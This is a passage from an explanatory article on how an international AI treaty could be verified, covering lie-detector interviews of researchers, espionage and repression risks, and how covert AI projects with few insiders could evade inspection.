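AI researchers often know trade secrets, and some know military secrets, so Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions. This limit would work better with a lie detector than in an ordinary interview, where the questioner needs to ask about details to find inconsistencies.

The choice of interviewer also matters, because interviews could help governments recruit spies. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would interview each other's researchers and draw on their own intelligence services to verify compliance. Even if every question were proper, American officials would meet thousands of Chinese scientists and learn which ones seemed unhappy, and Chinese officials could do the same with American scientists. An international agency would be less likely to recruit spies, though some of its employees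 might also report to their own governments.

### Using the detector on critics

A government with a reliable lie detector could ask its own officials whether they had spoken to a journalist, or ask students whether they supported the opposition. A 5% false positive rate is a serious problem for inspectors who need to convince a rival, but a secret police force may be willing to punish a few innocent people.

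Scher warns that governments could misuse verification for political repression, and notes that some methods carry much more risk than others. Whistleblower programmes carry little risk. Lie detection seems to be among the riskiest methods, because the same machine works on any topic, including politics, whereas a device that monitors AI chips reveals very little about a person's politics.

Scher and colleagues answer a broader version of this objection. They concede that governments could abuse the treaty's powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because a group of perhaps fewer than ten people who controlled an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. This is a reason to accept some risk for the sake of a treaty, but it does not show that the treaty needs lie detectors, because countries could track chips and protect whistleblowers without them.

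They suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards for the treaty as a whole. For lie detectors, this might mean keeping the machines in storage that no country could open alone and allowing only questions about the treaty. But each government would want its engineers to examine the detector to check that nobody had rigged it. Those engineers could then build another one at home, where no treaty would limit the questions.

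Scher's disagreement with Baker and colleagues therefore depends partly on whether governments would develop reliable lie detectors anyway. If they would, refusing to develop them for a treaty gives up the benefit while preventing little of the harm. But they might not, judging by the polygraph, which American agencies used for decades while spending very little on making it more accurate. In that case, a well-funded treaty programme could produce a working detector that governments would not otherwise have.

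### When fewer people know

All of these methods depend on how many people a covert project needs. Large teams built the models in Barnett's study, and Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors. If AI systems take over this work, as Scher thinks they may, a covert project will need chips but few or no human experts.

The table shows what would happen as fewer people know about the project. It uses the same 20,000 researchers, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate, and a 1% yearly chance that each insider reports it.

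| People who know | Chance that a random 1,000 includes at least one | Flags if inspectors question all 20,000 | Chance of a report within a year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | over 99.9% | 200 | 87% |
| 20 | 64% | 38 | 18% |
| 2 | 10% | 22 | 2% |

An honest country would produce 20 flags, so in the last row even this very accurate detector could not tell it apart from the cheating country. Whistleblowing fails for the same reason. Questioning the AI systems that did the research might help, but only if inspectors could find them.

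Baker and colleagues think that even if AI systems did all the engineering, people would still lead the organisation, build the data centre and keep it running. Inspectors might therefore need to question fewer scientists and more electricians, builders and officials who approve budgets. Many of these people would know about the data centre but not what its computers were doing, so their honest answers might reveal only that it existed.

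That could still be enough if the building was large. But running a finished AI model takes far fewer chips than training one, and installing a hundred chips in an ordinary office building would take few builders and attract little attention. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for an agreement.

To prevent this situation, Scher proposes restricting the development of AI systems that can do AI research and stopping existing ones from spreading. Once such a system is running on hidden chips, inspectors may be able to interview only the few people who ordered the project. Inspectors would have a much better chance of finding a witness if the agreement began while the work still needed hundreds of people.
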